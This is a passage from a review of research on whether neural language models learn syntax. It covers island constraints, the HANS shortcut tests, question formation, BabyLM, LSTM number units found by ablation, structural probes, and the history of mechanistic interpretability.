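Islands also have exceptions. English speakers dislike "What did Tom get mad because Phil forgot to say?" but are more tolerant of "What does Evan get grumpy if he is told to do?". Chaves took 24 such questions, which 38 people had rated on a five-point scale in an earlier experiment, and adapted the five highest-rated and the five lowest-rated to the four-way design. For both models, the interaction inside these clauses was statistically indistinguishable from zero in both sets. The models seem to treat all such clauses as islands, which is right for the sentences Wilcox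 and colleagues tried but too strict for others. This evidence is suggestive at most, because there were only ten items and even the five highest-rated averaged only 3.3.

Negation can block a gap for reasons of meaning. "Which country weren't you born in?" is odd because it presupposes that the person was born in every country but one. Chaves tested sentences about how fast a truck had or had not been driven and found that adding "not" made no significant difference to either model's interaction. His results were more mixed for sentences like "This was the problem which there were many mathematicians who worked on for years", where the relative clause does allow a gap. The interaction was positive in both models, but only roughly 1.5 bits, compared with about 4 in simple sentences.

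He also found a flaw in one of the positive results. *What Syntactic Structures block Dependencies in RNN Language Models?* had reported that the models learned to avoid "I know what color you bought __ car". But "what color car" is bad English in any context, so a model could reject the sentence without knowing anything about gaps.

Chaves's experiments show that the two LSTMs had learned less than a speaker knows. The experiments do not identify which surface regularities the models used instead, and a model that partly knows a rule can behave much like one that uses a shortcut. Some of the failures are also ambiguous because Chaves thinks that meaning and context explain many islands, so a model that misses those islands might have learned the syntax but be weak in semantics.

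The control for gender showed that the models carry some earlier information into islands, but their limits on gaps could still come from their architecture rather than from English. Kush and his co-authors pointed out that English data alone cannot settle this, and turned to Norwegian, which has fewer islands. Kobzeva's doctoral thesis on the same issue reports that neural language models captured some of the differences between languages in whether embedded questions allow gaps. A limit of the architecture would have affected every language alike, so this result supports the view that the models learned from the text. The thesis also describes the models' handling of gaps as brittle, with rules sometimes too broad and sometimes too narrow.

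### Right answers from shared words

In natural language inference, a program reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. The task requires some grasp of sentence structure, since "The judge was paid by the actor" implies that the actor paid the judge, not that the judge paid the actor. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that programs could do well on the usual test by checking for shared words, and described three such shortcuts.

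| Accept the second sentence if ... | Example of a wrong acceptance |
|---|---|
| all its words occur in the first | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor |
| it is an unbroken stretch of the first | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced |
| it is a complete phrase or clause of the first | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept |

Training on the standard dataset, MNLI, does little to discourage these shortcuts. Among its examples in which the first sentence contains all the words of the second, 2,158 fit the word-sharing shortcut and 261 contradict it. McCoy and colleagues therefore built a test called HANS, with 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. The shortcuts give the right answer for half of these pairs.

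"Right for the Wrong Reasons" tested four systems, including BERT, that had been trained on MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence implies another. All four did well on MNLI's own test. On HANS, they were almost always right when a shortcut gave the right answer, the shortcut being to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. When the shortcut gave the wrong answer, most scores were below 10%, although guessing would give 50%. BERT always judged that a sentence such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" implies "The lawyer saw the doctor".

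People recruited online also found HANS difficult and got 76% right. Their total score doesn't show why they made errors, but they did about equally well on both halves, so the errors did not come from the shortcuts.

BERT failed even though it could tell subjects from objects. Earlier work had found that the same version did well on subject-verb agreement, which requires this distinction. McCoy and colleagues concluded that MNLI had not shown BERT how the distinction bears on inference. In support, they added 30,000 examples built like those in HANS to the training data, increasing its size by about 8%, and the systems then did very well, except for one that ignored word order. The improvement carried over only partly to sentence types they had held back. When they held back valid inferences from passive sentences, BERT got all of them wrong, probably because every passive in the new examples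 was paired with an invalid inference.

These systems date from 2019 or earlier and were trained to classify sentence pairs, so their scores are weak evidence about current language models. Inferring knowledge from behavior is still difficult, because a model can score high by using a shortcut, or score near zero even though it has the relevant grammatical information, if it does not apply that information to the task.

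### Two rules that fit the same training data

Most MNLI examples happened to fit both a shortcut and the correct rule, while HANS included sentences on which the two differ. Experimenters can create this situation on purpose by training a network only on examples that two rules explain equally well, then testing it on examples where the rules give different results. Since the training data favored neither rule, the network's behavior on the test must come from its own bias toward one kind of generalization.

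English yes-or-no questions are the classic case. "The zebra does chuckle" becomes "Does the zebra chuckle?", and a learner could explain this in two ways:

- Move-main: bring the auxiliary verb of the main clause to the front.
- Move-first: bring the first auxiliary in the sentence to the front.

The two rules produce different questions when the subject contains a relative clause with its own auxiliary. From "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle", move-main gives "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?" and move-first gives "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?". Chomsky assumed that children rarely hear such questions. He and others took the fact that children still end up with move-main as evidence that they are born with a preference for rules based on structure.

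McCoy, Frank and Linzen tested neural networks on this problem in 2018 and again in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020). One network read a statement from a small artificial fragment of English, and a second wrote the question. In the 2018 study, all the designs succeeded on new sentences of the kinds they had been trained on, so this ordinary test could not distinguish them. They failed in different ways on sentences where the rules give different questions.

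The 2020 study found that some designs tended toward move-main, but not reliably. Every factor it varied could change the outcome, and Linzen and Baroni note that even changing a design's random starting weights had a large effect. Networks whose gates make counting difficult tended toward move-main, plausibly because finding the first auxiliary requires some way of counting.

A preference for move-main might also be specific to questions, so McCoy, Frank and Linzen added a task in which the network had to change a verb from past to present tense. This required choosing between forms such as "swims" and "swim", and the training sentences again fitted both a structural rule and one based on word order. Even the ordinary networks that had learned move-main for questions now preferred the word-order rule. Only one kind of model reliably followed the structural rule on both tasks. It combined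 words in the order of a parse tree, both when reading and when writing, and the experimenters supplied the correct trees. Its success shows that built-in structure helps, but it is poor evidence that a learner can find the structure alone.

### Learning from as much language as a child hears

Experiments with small artificial languages don't show what a network would do with realistic input. Several groups have since trained models on roughly the amount of language a child hears, many of them for the BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition with limits of 10 million and 100 million words. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares the results.

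The best of these models scored 81% on BLiMP after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, close to the 88.6% that individual speakers scored. But the handwritten rules of Vázquez Martínez and colleagues reached 84%, so scores in this range are weak evidence that a model has learned grammatical structure.

Models score lower on tests of the disputed cases. PoSH-Bench, a 2026 set of minimal pairs, covers constructions used in arguments for inborn grammar. A GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65% overall and barely above chance on question formation. Training on more text, up to 50 million words, did not improve results on questions, and neither did changing the kind of text. In 2023, Yedetore and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on 9.6 million words of conversations with children, then had them turn statements into questions. According to Bazin and colleagues,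 these models failed to follow the structural rule.

Another benchmark tests whether a model tends to generalize from surface properties, such as whether "the" comes before "a", or from grammatical ones, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing". Most entries in the first BabyLM challenge favored surface properties. The winner in the 100-million-word category leaned weakly toward grammatical ones, so Bazin and colleagues overstate the result when they write that the models align with surface generalization "systematically".

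Bazin and colleagues mainly conclude that models trained on about as much data as a child gets do not support some researchers' claim that language models refute the argument for inborn grammar. They add that the models' failures don't prove that inborn grammar is needed either, because another model might succeed.

The comparison with children is rough, with some differences favoring the models and others favoring children. Children reach adult-like syntax at about five, after hearing roughly 50 million words, and they hear each utterance once. Most of the models went through their text between three and ten times. But they learned from text alone, without anything to look at or anyone to talk to. Researchers disagree about what a child's input consists of, so the share of transcribed speech in the training data ranged from none to all. Varying this share made little consistent difference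 to the scores, which Bazin and colleagues take as a sign that models and children learn differently.

A much larger model, trained on trillions of words, has very likely seen many questions like the one about the zebras that don't dance, which fit only one of the two rules. If it forms such questions correctly, that shows it learned from this evidence, but not which rule it would have preferred without it.

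### How far better tests can go

Each of these methods rules out particular alternatives, and a baseline rules out only strategies it could use itself. The five-word counting model in the original BLiMP study scored far below chance on the two agreement paradigms with distracting nouns, so short word sequences cannot explain a good score there. But its failure doesn't rule out the first-noun rule, which gets all of those pairs right and which no five-word model can follow over a long distance.

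Training a model on ambiguous data is more powerful, but experimenters must control everything in its training set. This method also tests how a type of learner generalizes, and the result can change with the starting weights. When a company has already trained a model on most of the web, experimenters can only look for test sentences on which the rival rules disagree.

It is worth looking for non-grammatical explanations of a model's success. A rule that chooses the right verb in nonsense sentences, across relative clauses, and after an introductory phrase has to be sensitive to how words group together, so these tests quickly rule out simple rules about word order. Bock and Miller narrowed down the explanations for human errors in the same way. Kodner and Gupta suggest that if a model solves problems only a syntactic model could solve, we might, for practical purposes, treat it as having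 learned syntax.

A model might have one general rule for agreement or many narrow rules that each cover one kind of sentence, a difference that matters to linguists. With enough narrow rules, the two kinds of model get the same test scores. Testing a new kind of sentence reveals the difference only if none of the narrow rules happens to fit it.

*Filler-gaps that neural networks fail to generalize* (2020) tried to separate the two possibilities with a behavioral test of whether different constructions with gaps prime each other. The models seemed to represent the existence of gaps in general, but there was no evidence that they had learned any of the grammatical constraints the constructions share. The first finding relies on the kind of priming measure whose results Kodner and Gupta had reproduced with a counting model, so it needs controls for word order and vocabulary before it can count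 as evidence of a shared rule.

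## Why did researchers start looking inside the models?

Researchers could read or change a network's hidden states to try to tell which of several rival rules it followed, without writing more and more test sentences. People who had helped build the behavioral tests did much of the early work of this kind on agreement. They kept the same task and often the same network, the English LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues released in 2018.

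Linzen and colleagues had begun looking inside their network in 2016. Besides the unit that switched to the second noun at "that", their plots showed one unit that held the number of the main subject, one that followed the most recent noun, and one that tracked whether the current word was inside a relative clause. But they did not test whether the network's answers depended on any of these units, and they wrote that their analysis "only scratches the surface".

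The researchers who looked inside the models mostly wanted to know things that accuracy scores don't measure. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, noted that the 2018 results did not show which parts of the LSTM store grammatical number, or in what form. They also wanted to find the point at which the LSTM goes wrong in sentences where it chooses the wrong verb form. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, were more concerned with the dispute over whether the networks relied on shortcuts, in which both sides had argued mainly from the networks' outputs.

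Researchers also had an engineering reason. The survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) explains that neural networks were replacing systems that relied on many explicit features. Much of the analysis was about how the networks captured the linguistic concepts that the older systems had used as features.

### Reading the number word by word

Giulianelli and colleagues trained probes, which they called diagnostic classifiers, on Gulordava's English LSTM, a model with two layers of 650 units. They ran the model on 1,000 sentences with exactly five words between subject and verb. After every word, they recorded five lists of numbers from each layer: the hidden activation, the memory cell that carries information forward, and the three gates that control what the cell forgets, takes in and passes on. They labeled every list "singular" or "plural" according to the sentence's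 verb, then trained ten classifiers, one for each kind of list in each layer.

They tested the classifiers separately on sentences where the LSTM preferred the right verb and sentences where it preferred the wrong one. The classifier for the second layer's memory cell did best. Averaged over the words of a sentence, it was right 91% of the time when the LSTM chose correctly and 65% of the time when the LSTM did not. In the first layer the figures were 76% and 58%.

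To see how an LSTM's encoding of the subject's number changed over a sentence, researchers borrowed a method from neuroscience. They took sentences with an attractor three words after the subject, like "The keys to the cabinet right here are", and trained a separate classifier at each position from the subject to the verb. Then they tested every classifier at every other position. If the LSTM stored "plural" the same way throughout, a classifier trained at "keys" should also work at "right".

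In sentences the LSTM processed correctly, classifiers trained at positions between the subject and the verb were largely interchangeable, but those trained at the subject or the verb did poorly at other positions. Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that the LSTM represents number in at least two ways, a short-lived one around the subject and a more stable one that carries the number forward.

When the LSTM chose the wrong verb, the classifier's accuracy dropped below chance after the attractor. The researchers concluded that the state no longer contained the information. But below-chance accuracy usually means that a classifier is detecting the opposite number, so the state may well have contained the attractor's number instead. More surprisingly, accuracy in these sentences was already lower at the subject and the word after it, before any attractor had appeared. The errors seemed to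 start with how the LSTM had stored the subject.

### Correcting the state

This suggested an experiment, in which Giulianelli and colleagues paused the LSTM after it had read a sentence up to the subject. They had the classifiers predict the verb's number from the hidden activations and memory cells, and used the error in these predictions to calculate which way each activation would have to change to make them more accurate. They shifted the activations slightly in that direction and let the LSTM read the rest of the sentence as usual.

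After "An official estimate issued in 2003", the unaltered LSTM gave "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests". With the correction, "suggests" was clearly more probable, mainly because the probability of "suggest" had fallen. The probabilities of the words in between barely changed. On Gulordava's English test, the correction raised accuracy from 78.1% to 85.4% for the original sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% for the nonsense versions.

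The first of these gains is only three sentences, since the LSTM went from 32 to 35 correct out of the 41 original sentences. The nonsense versions are better evidence, because there are 369 of them and the correction fixed about 18 more answers than it spoiled.

A classifier alone shows only that grammatical number can be read from the hidden state. Giulianelli and colleagues intervened by changing that state, and the LSTM's choice of verb changed with it. If the LSTM ignored the pattern the classifiers had found, changing the activations along that pattern should not have affected the verb. The effect also lasted beyond the subject and spread to the gates, which the researchers had not altered directly. They also presented the method as a way to improve language models, but that is less convincing because the correction requires someone to supply the right answer for each sentence.

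### Two units out of 1,300

Giulianelli and colleagues had located grammatical number in whole layers, and Lakretz and colleagues tested whether particular units encoded it. They set the activation of each of the 1,300 units in the same English LSTM to zero, one at a time, and reran the agreement tests after each change. Most of their test sentences came from templates, with 600 sentences for every combination of singular and plural nouns.

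Two units, 776 and 988, stood out. The table shows the percentage of correct verbs with and without them. "Little change" means a drop of less than ten percentage points.

| Sentence | Whole network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys greet | 100 | little change | little change |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | little change |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | little change |
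| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | little change | 54.2 |
| The boy near the car greets | 99.2 | little change | little change |

When Lakretz and colleagues removed unit 776 from the LSTM, its accuracy at verb agreement fell to chance on sentences with a plural subject followed by a singular attractor. Removing unit 988 had the same effect when the subject was singular and the attractor plural. Removing any other single unit did not consistently have this effect. They therefore called 776 the plural unit and 988 the singular unit.

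With the 2016 corpus sentences alone, the experimenters would have found only the plural unit. Removing it lowered accuracy on those sentences from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing the singular unit made no comparable difference. To find the singular unit, they had to test sentences with a singular subject and a plural attractor separately, so the internal analysis still relied on carefully designed behavioral tests.

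When the verb directly follows the subject, neither of the two number units matters much, because other units also encode number. Lakretz and colleagues trained a classifier on the whole network except those two units. It could identify the subject's number for a few words, but switched to the next noun's number when that noun appeared. They found ten units that encode number over this short range, and removing all ten hurt performance on the easy sentences. So the LSTM had one mechanism that works like the nearest-noun shortcut and another that preserves the subject's number when later nouns appear.

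### How the network stores and releases the number

Each unit in an LSTM has a memory cell, a single number that it updates at every word:

new cell = forget gate × old cell + input gate × candidate

The candidate is a value between −1 and 1 that the network computes from the current word and its previous state. Both gates have values between 0 and 1. A forget gate near 1 keeps the old value, despite its name, and one near 0 erases it. An input gate near 1 adds the candidate to the stored value.

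The next table uses invented, idealized numbers to show the plural unit through "The boys near the car". Before "boys", the cell contains 0.3 from earlier words.

| Word | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | New cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boys | 0 | 1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| near | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.9 |
| the | 1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| car | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.9 |

At the subject, "boys", the unit clears its cell and stores a strongly negative value to represent "plural". Over the next words, the closed input gate keeps "car" out and the open forget gate preserves the stored value. If the gates had been set at "car" as they were at "boys", the cell's value would have jumped to 0.8 and the unit would have lost the information that the subject was plural.

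A third gate, the output gate, controls when the rest of the network receives the stored value. It opens just before the verb. The unit's weights to plural verb forms in the output layer have the opposite sign from its weights to singular ones, so the negative value raises the probability of "greet" relative to "greets". The singular unit works the same way for singular subjects.

The gates Lakretz and colleagues observed behaved much like this, except that the input gate stayed slightly open for one word after the subject. The researchers speculate that this helps with compound nouns, where the second noun determines whether the subject is singular or plural.

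These results don't rule out the first-noun shortcut. The subject is the first noun in every template, so two units that stored only that noun's number would produce the same results. The evidence for something more syntactic comes from what controls the gates.

Lakretz and colleagues looked for units in an LSTM that track sentence structure. For each word in 1,303 sentences, they counted how many phrases were open, or begun but not yet ended. In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", the count climbs to six at "teachers" and falls to two at "are". They chose the sentences so that the count did not simply increase with a word's position. A regression on the LSTM's hidden states accounted for about 85% of the variation in the count, with much of the regression's weight on a small set of units. Removing that set lowered accuracy on subject-verb agreement more than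 removing random sets of the same size in four of the five tests with a noun between subject and verb, and the fifth result was borderline.

The activity of unit 1150, one of the set, consistently rose after the subject, stayed high until the main verb and dropped right afterwards. It stayed high even through a relative clause with its own verb, so the drop did not simply follow the next verb.

Unit 1150 also had exceptionally strong connections to both number units. While it is active, these connections push the number units' forget gates toward 1 and their input gates toward 0, so the units keep the number they have stored. When unit 1150's activity turns negative at the end of the dependency, the effect reverses and the number units can store new information.

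Lakretz and colleagues concluded that superficial heuristics can't entirely explain the LSTM's agreement, and that it had to some extent learned structure from raw text. Their conclusion about unit 1150 rests more on its activity and connections than on ablation. They removed each unit in turn, and removing unit 1150 alone did not reduce accuracy to chance the way removing a number unit did, probably because the number units receive similar signals from elsewhere.

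They also noticed that the two number units were almost always right, even in sentences where the LSTM chose the wrong verb. They suspected that the short-range units had interfered. The accuracy of the number units conflicts slightly with Giulianelli and colleagues' finding that the number was already corrupted at the subject, since both groups studied the same network. The results may differ because the classifiers took whole layers as input, and the short-range units in those layers far outnumber the two number units.

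### A failure that the mechanism predicted

If only one or two units can carry a subject's grammatical number over a distance, the LSTM should struggle when it has to carry two numbers at once. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues tested this in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), using sentences like "The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters". The network has to remember the number of "boy" until "knows", and the number of "farmer" until "watches". Once the number units hold the number of "boy", they cannot also store that of "farmer". So the LSTM should get the outer verb, "knows", right and fail on the inner one, "watches", even though the outer verb is much farther from its subject.

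They used Italian, partly because Gulordava's Italian network handles nested sentences better than the English one. To check that the mechanism was not an accident of one network, they first trained 19 more LSTMs that differed only in their random starting weights. They then removed the most important units one after another in all 20. For plural subjects followed by a singular noun, removing two units reduced average accuracy to chance. Removing more reduced it to around 10%, which means that the damaged networks treated nearly every subject as singular. In 19 of the 20, the top unit stored and protected the subject's number, as in English, though in seven of those 19 a single unit handled both singular and plural, with positive values for one and negative for the other. A similarly small group of units carried grammatical gender.

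The main experiment compared four kinds of sentence, here in translation:

| Type | Example | Prediction for the inner verb |
|---|---|---|
| One after the other, short | The son says that the boy **loves** | good |
| One after the other, long | The son says that the friend next to the boy **knows** | good |
| Nested, short | The son that the boy **observes** avoids | no clear prediction |
| Nested, long | The son that the girl next to the fathers **loves** avoids | poor |

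The LSTM made almost no errors when one dependency ended before the next began. The top number unit returned to its resting value after "says" and then stored the number of the second subject. This is also evidence against a simple first-noun rule, under which the unit would have kept the number of "son". In the short nested sentences, the LSTM made many errors on the inner verb but stayed above chance, presumably with help from the short-range units. In the long nested sentences, it did worse than chance on the inner verb when the two subjects differed in number, because it gave that verb the number of the outer subject.

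Lakretz and colleagues then asked whether people have a similar bottleneck. Sixty-one Italian psychology students read sentences one word at a time, at two words per second, and had to report anything wrong with them. Each student saw 540 sentences, a third of which contained a verb that didn't agree in number with its subject. The researchers counted an error when a student missed one of these verbs.

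When the subjects differed in number, the students missed more violations on the inner verb than on the outer one, as predicted. The results did not confirm a second prediction, that a longer inner dependency would make this interference worse. The students made more errors on the long sentences, but mismatched subjects did not increase errors significantly more there than in the short ones. On the inner verb of the long sentences, the students stayed just above chance (p = 0.028), while the LSTM had fallen below it.

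The internal analysis had therefore predicted which unusual sentences the network would get wrong, and in which direction it would err. It would have been hard to guess from the network's previous scores that the inner verb, which is closer to its subject, would be the harder one. Marvin and Linzen's English LSTM had done much better on the inner verb than on the outer one in short nested sentences. Their network and scoring method were different, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that every LSTM shows the Italian pattern.

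The result is weaker evidence about people. The outer verb could be easier for several reasons, and Lakretz and colleagues say that the differences raise doubts about whether people use the same mechanism. They suggest that people and the LSTM could still differ only in degree, with the LSTM able to hold one long dependency and people two. They do not think the gap comes merely from too little training text, because the network's 80 million words exceed what a child hears in the first three years.

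### The BlackboxNLP workshops

In October 2018, Afra Alishahi, Grzegorz Chrupała and Tal Linzen held a workshop called BlackboxNLP for people trying to find out what neural language systems had learned. According to their report, *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2019), the workshop received 75 submissions and more than 600 people signed up. It included both behavioral and internal studies, among them Ravfogel and colleagues' work on Basque, Wilcox and colleagues' work on gaps, and *Under the Hood*, which won the award for best paper.

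The work came from many places. Giulianelli's group was in Amsterdam, and Lakretz worked in Paris with co-authors in Amsterdam and later Milan. Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman at New York University compared networks trained for different purposes and found that those trained to predict the next word learned the most about syntax. In 2019, Kevin Clark, Christopher Manning and colleagues at Stanford looked for grammatical relations in BERT's attention weights.

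Alishahi and colleagues saw the lack of an agreed way to evaluate the new methods as a major challenge. Many submissions checked only whether an explanation looked reasonable. But a reason that seems sensible to a person may not be what caused the model's decision, and a probe might have learned the task itself instead of revealing information already in the network.

### A second community

Researchers now usually call this kind of work mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the term to Chris Olah. He first used it publicly in 2020, in a series of articles by OpenAI researchers about networks that classify images, to distinguish his approach from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a network's answer. Olah and his colleagues looked for circuits, groups of connected units that together carry out a computation. In 2021,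 after several of them moved to the AI company Anthropic, they turned to language models.

Lakretz and colleagues had already used much of this vocabulary. In their 2019 abstract, they wrote that there was "no mechanistic understanding" of how LSTMs handle agreement, and they described the syntax unit and the two number units as the core of a "neural" circuit. Saphra and Wiegreffe's strictest definition of the field requires a causal explanation in terms of a network's intermediate states. Zeroing units and observing the effect on the verb fits that definition, but training a classifier alone does not.

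Saphra and Wiegreffe describe two communities that had little contact for some years, so the resemblance does not show that the later researchers learned from the earlier ones. Many of the newcomers came from outside language research, often because they worried that advanced AI might be catastrophic. Until mid-2023 they mostly published on blogs and forums, where few linguistically minded researchers saw their work. When they began submitting to academic conferences, some of the older community complained that they were reinventing probes and other familiar tools. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the newcomers replied that their detailed accounts of mechanisms gave a deeper understanding of what models do.

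On methods, Saphra and Wiegreffe largely agree with the complaint. They see the newer work on language models as a direct continuation of the older field, including its arguments about correlation and causation. For example, researchers who extract features from hidden states are now asked to confirm them by intervening, much as Giulianelli and colleagues did with their classifiers in 2018. Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. A popular guide credited it to a 2022 paper, but two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

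They also count the induction head among the new contributions. It is a mechanism in transformers that continues repeated patterns. After "A B A B A", one attention head works with another to find what followed "A" earlier and predict "B". Researchers had already described what single attention heads do, but the discovery of induction heads explained how heads work together. They consider the whole circuits approach to have been new in image research.

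*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, includes studies of small recurrent networks from the early 1990s in its history of the field. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey still awaiting peer review, returns to the question of whether models rely on shortcuts, this time for transformers. It concludes that large models reuse some internal mechanisms for grammar, but that how well these work depends on how frequent the words and constructions are. It also warns that finding a circuit is easier than showing that it implements a general rule.

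## Does grammatical information found inside a model show that the model uses it?

In 2018 Giulianelli and colleagues trained classifiers, called probes, to read the subject's number from an LSTM's hidden states, then altered those states and found that the model's choice of verb changed. Many later studies only trained probes, because a probe takes little compute to train and researchers can build one for any property that linguists have labels for. By 2019 researchers had moved from probing for a single feature, singular or plural, to probing for the parse tree of a whole sentence.

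### Finding a tree by measuring distances

John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced the structural probe in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (2019). It looks for a dependency tree, in which every word but one is linked to the word it depends on. In "The keys to the cabinet rust", under one common scheme, "keys" depends on the verb "rust", the first "The" and "cabinet" depend on "keys", and "to" and the second "the" depend on "cabinet". The number of links between each pair of words describes the tree completely, because connecting every pair that is one link apart reproduces it.

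| Pair | Steps apart in the sentence | Links apart in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| keys, rust | 4 | 1 |
| cabinet, rust | 1 | 2 |
| keys, cabinet | 3 | 1 |
| to, rust | 3 | 3 |

A hidden state is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in space, and any two words in a sentence are some distance apart in that space. Hewitt and Manning looked for a matrix B that transforms the hidden states so that these distances match the number of links in the tree. In the notation of Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, the training procedure picks the B that makes this sum as small as possible:

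Σ_S (1/|S|²) Σ_i,j | d_ij − ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² |

Here h_i and h_j are the hidden states of two words in sentence S, d_ij is the number of links between them, and ‖ ‖² is the squared length of a vector. A sentence with |S| words has |S|² pairs, so dividing by |S|² keeps long sentences from dominating.

The probe uses squared distances because they can exactly match the number of links between words in a tree. If every link has its own dimension and "rust" is at zero, "keys" is one unit along the first dimension, and "cabinet" is one unit along the first and one along the second. The squared distance from "cabinet" to "rust" is then 1² + 1² = 2, the number of links between them. The ordinary distance is about 1.41.

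To parse a new sentence, the experimenter computes the distance between every pair of words and connects the words into the tree with the smallest total distance. The score, called UUAS, is the share of the true links that this tree contains. A probe that attached "rust" to "cabinet" instead of "keys" but got the other four links right would score 80%, even though the missed link is the only one that determines whether the verb should be "rust" or "rusts".

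Hewitt and Manning found that a suitable matrix exists for BERT and for ELMo, an earlier model built from LSTMs, but not for their baselines. Neither model was trained on parse trees.

### What the probe can learn by itself

The probe, however, is trained on thousands of sentences labeled with parse trees. A powerful enough probe might learn the task from those labels and need the hidden state only to identify each word. Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). For part-of-speech tagging, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so "cabinet" might always be type 17 and "keys" type 4. The language model cannot have learned these tags, because the experimenters made them up, so a probe that predicts them well has memorized them.

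They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A hypothetical probe that scores 96% on real tags and 60% on random ones has a selectivity of 36 points, while one that scores 97% and 93% has a selectivity of four. The second is slightly more accurate on the real tags, but its accuracy is much weaker evidence about the language model.

Popular probes for ELMo were not selective. Dropout, a standard way of restraining a network during training, did not fix this for probes with an extra layer, but other restraints did. Probes read parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, but they were much more selective on the second, so it is unclear which layer represents parts of speech better.

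A selective probe is good evidence that the information is in the hidden states. Yanai Elazar, Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues argued in *Amnesic Probing* (2021) that this does not show how the model uses the information, and tried removing it. They trained a linear classifier to read a property from BERT's hidden states, erased the directions the classifier relied on, and trained a new classifier on what remained. They repeated this until no linear classifier could recover the property, then had BERT predict words from the altered states. Because erasing any directions might hurt BERT's predictions, they also erased the same number of random directions for comparison.

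Removing information about parts of speech or the labels of dependency links from BERT made it worse at predicting words. Removing information about where phrases begin and end did not, although probes could read that information. Across the properties tested, how accurately a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much BERT's predictions depended on it.

The method misses information that a linear classifier cannot find, and it erases anything else that lies along the directions it removes. If performance drops after removing the information that marks words as verbs, for example, the cause might be the loss of some aspect of meaning that verbs share. But the finding that probing accuracy does not always match importance doesn't depend on any one property.

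### Better trees without better grammar

If language models relied on the trees that probes find in them, we might expect models with more accurate trees to do better on tests of grammar. Agarwal and colleagues looked for this relationship in 32 models with between 14 million and 8 billion parameters. Twenty-one process text from left to right, like GPT-2, seven use the words on both sides, like BERT, and four combine the two designs.

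They trained three kinds of syntax probe on about 40,000 automatically parsed newspaper sentences. The first was the structural probe, and the second was a variant that can only rotate the hidden states and stretch or shrink their dimensions. The third identifies which word each word depends on, so it also has to get the direction of each link right. For each model, they chose the layer where a probe worked best, usually one in the first half of the network. They then ran the probe on BLiMP's grammatical sentences and compared its score with the model's accuracy on BLiMP's sentence pairs.

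A correlation between the two could still mislead, because a generally better model might have both more informative hidden states, and so a higher probe score, and better grammar, without the second depending on the first. Agarwal and colleagues therefore added a control probe unrelated to sentence structure. It was trained to predict how far apart two words are in GloVe, an older system that gives each word the same list of numbers in every context. It compared only words with the same part of speech, so that it could not pick up grammatical categories indirectly. To check that the control probe ignored context, they had GPT-4o write ten sentences for each of 500 words. The probe's output for each word was nearly the same in all ten.

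With one data point per model, they fitted a straight line:

BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe score + error

The right half of the table gives the results when the control probe's score is in the equation too.

| Syntax probe | Slope β₁ | p | Adjusted R² | Slope with control | p | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 | 0.109 | 0.214 | 0.051 |
| Rotation and stretching | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 | 0.102 | 0.266 | 0.041 |
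| Which word it hangs from | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 | −0.048 | 0.700 | 0.091 |

A slope of 0.133 means that a model whose trees are ten points more accurate scores about 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. If there were no relationship, a slope at least this far from zero would still occur about 12% of the time, which is above the usual 5% cutoff for evidence. The equation accounts for roughly 5% of the differences between models, as measured by adjusted R², which corrects for the number of predictors. For the third probe, adding the control significantly improved the fit (p = 0.023), so the probe that ignores syntax contributed more than the one trained on syntax.

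The results were similar within single areas of grammar. For subject-verb agreement and filler-gap dependencies, where one would expect a parse tree to be most useful, the structural probe's slopes were slightly negative and far from significant.

Reflexives such as "themselves" were the exception, because the first two probes did predict accuracy on them, with adjusted R² of 0.27 and 0.36. Agarwal and colleagues distrust this result because the control probe also predicted accuracy in one area, irregular verb forms, where there was no reason to expect it. With so many combinations of probes and areas, a few correlations will appear by chance. That concern is fair, but the result for reflexives stayed significant when they added the control probe to the equation (p = 0.040 and 0.005), so it doesn't simply reflect better hidden states in general. The effect is small, since trees that are ten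 points more accurate go with about 1.7 points more accuracy on reflexives.

### One link, one sentence

A total score for the tree gives every link the same weight, but most links are irrelevant to any given pair of sentences. Agarwal and colleagues therefore took four of BLiMP's hardest paradigms, two on agreement and two on fillers and gaps, and checked only the link that should determine the answer. For agreement, this is the link between the subject and its verb.

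They counted a match when the probe found the link and the model got the pair right, or when both failed. In three of the four paradigms, most of the models had a match rate between 40% and 60%. The rate expected by chance depends on how often the probe and the model each succeed. If a probe finds the link in half of the sentences and its success is unrelated to the model's, they will match about half the time, however good the model is. Rates around 50% are therefore consistent with there being no relationship between the two.

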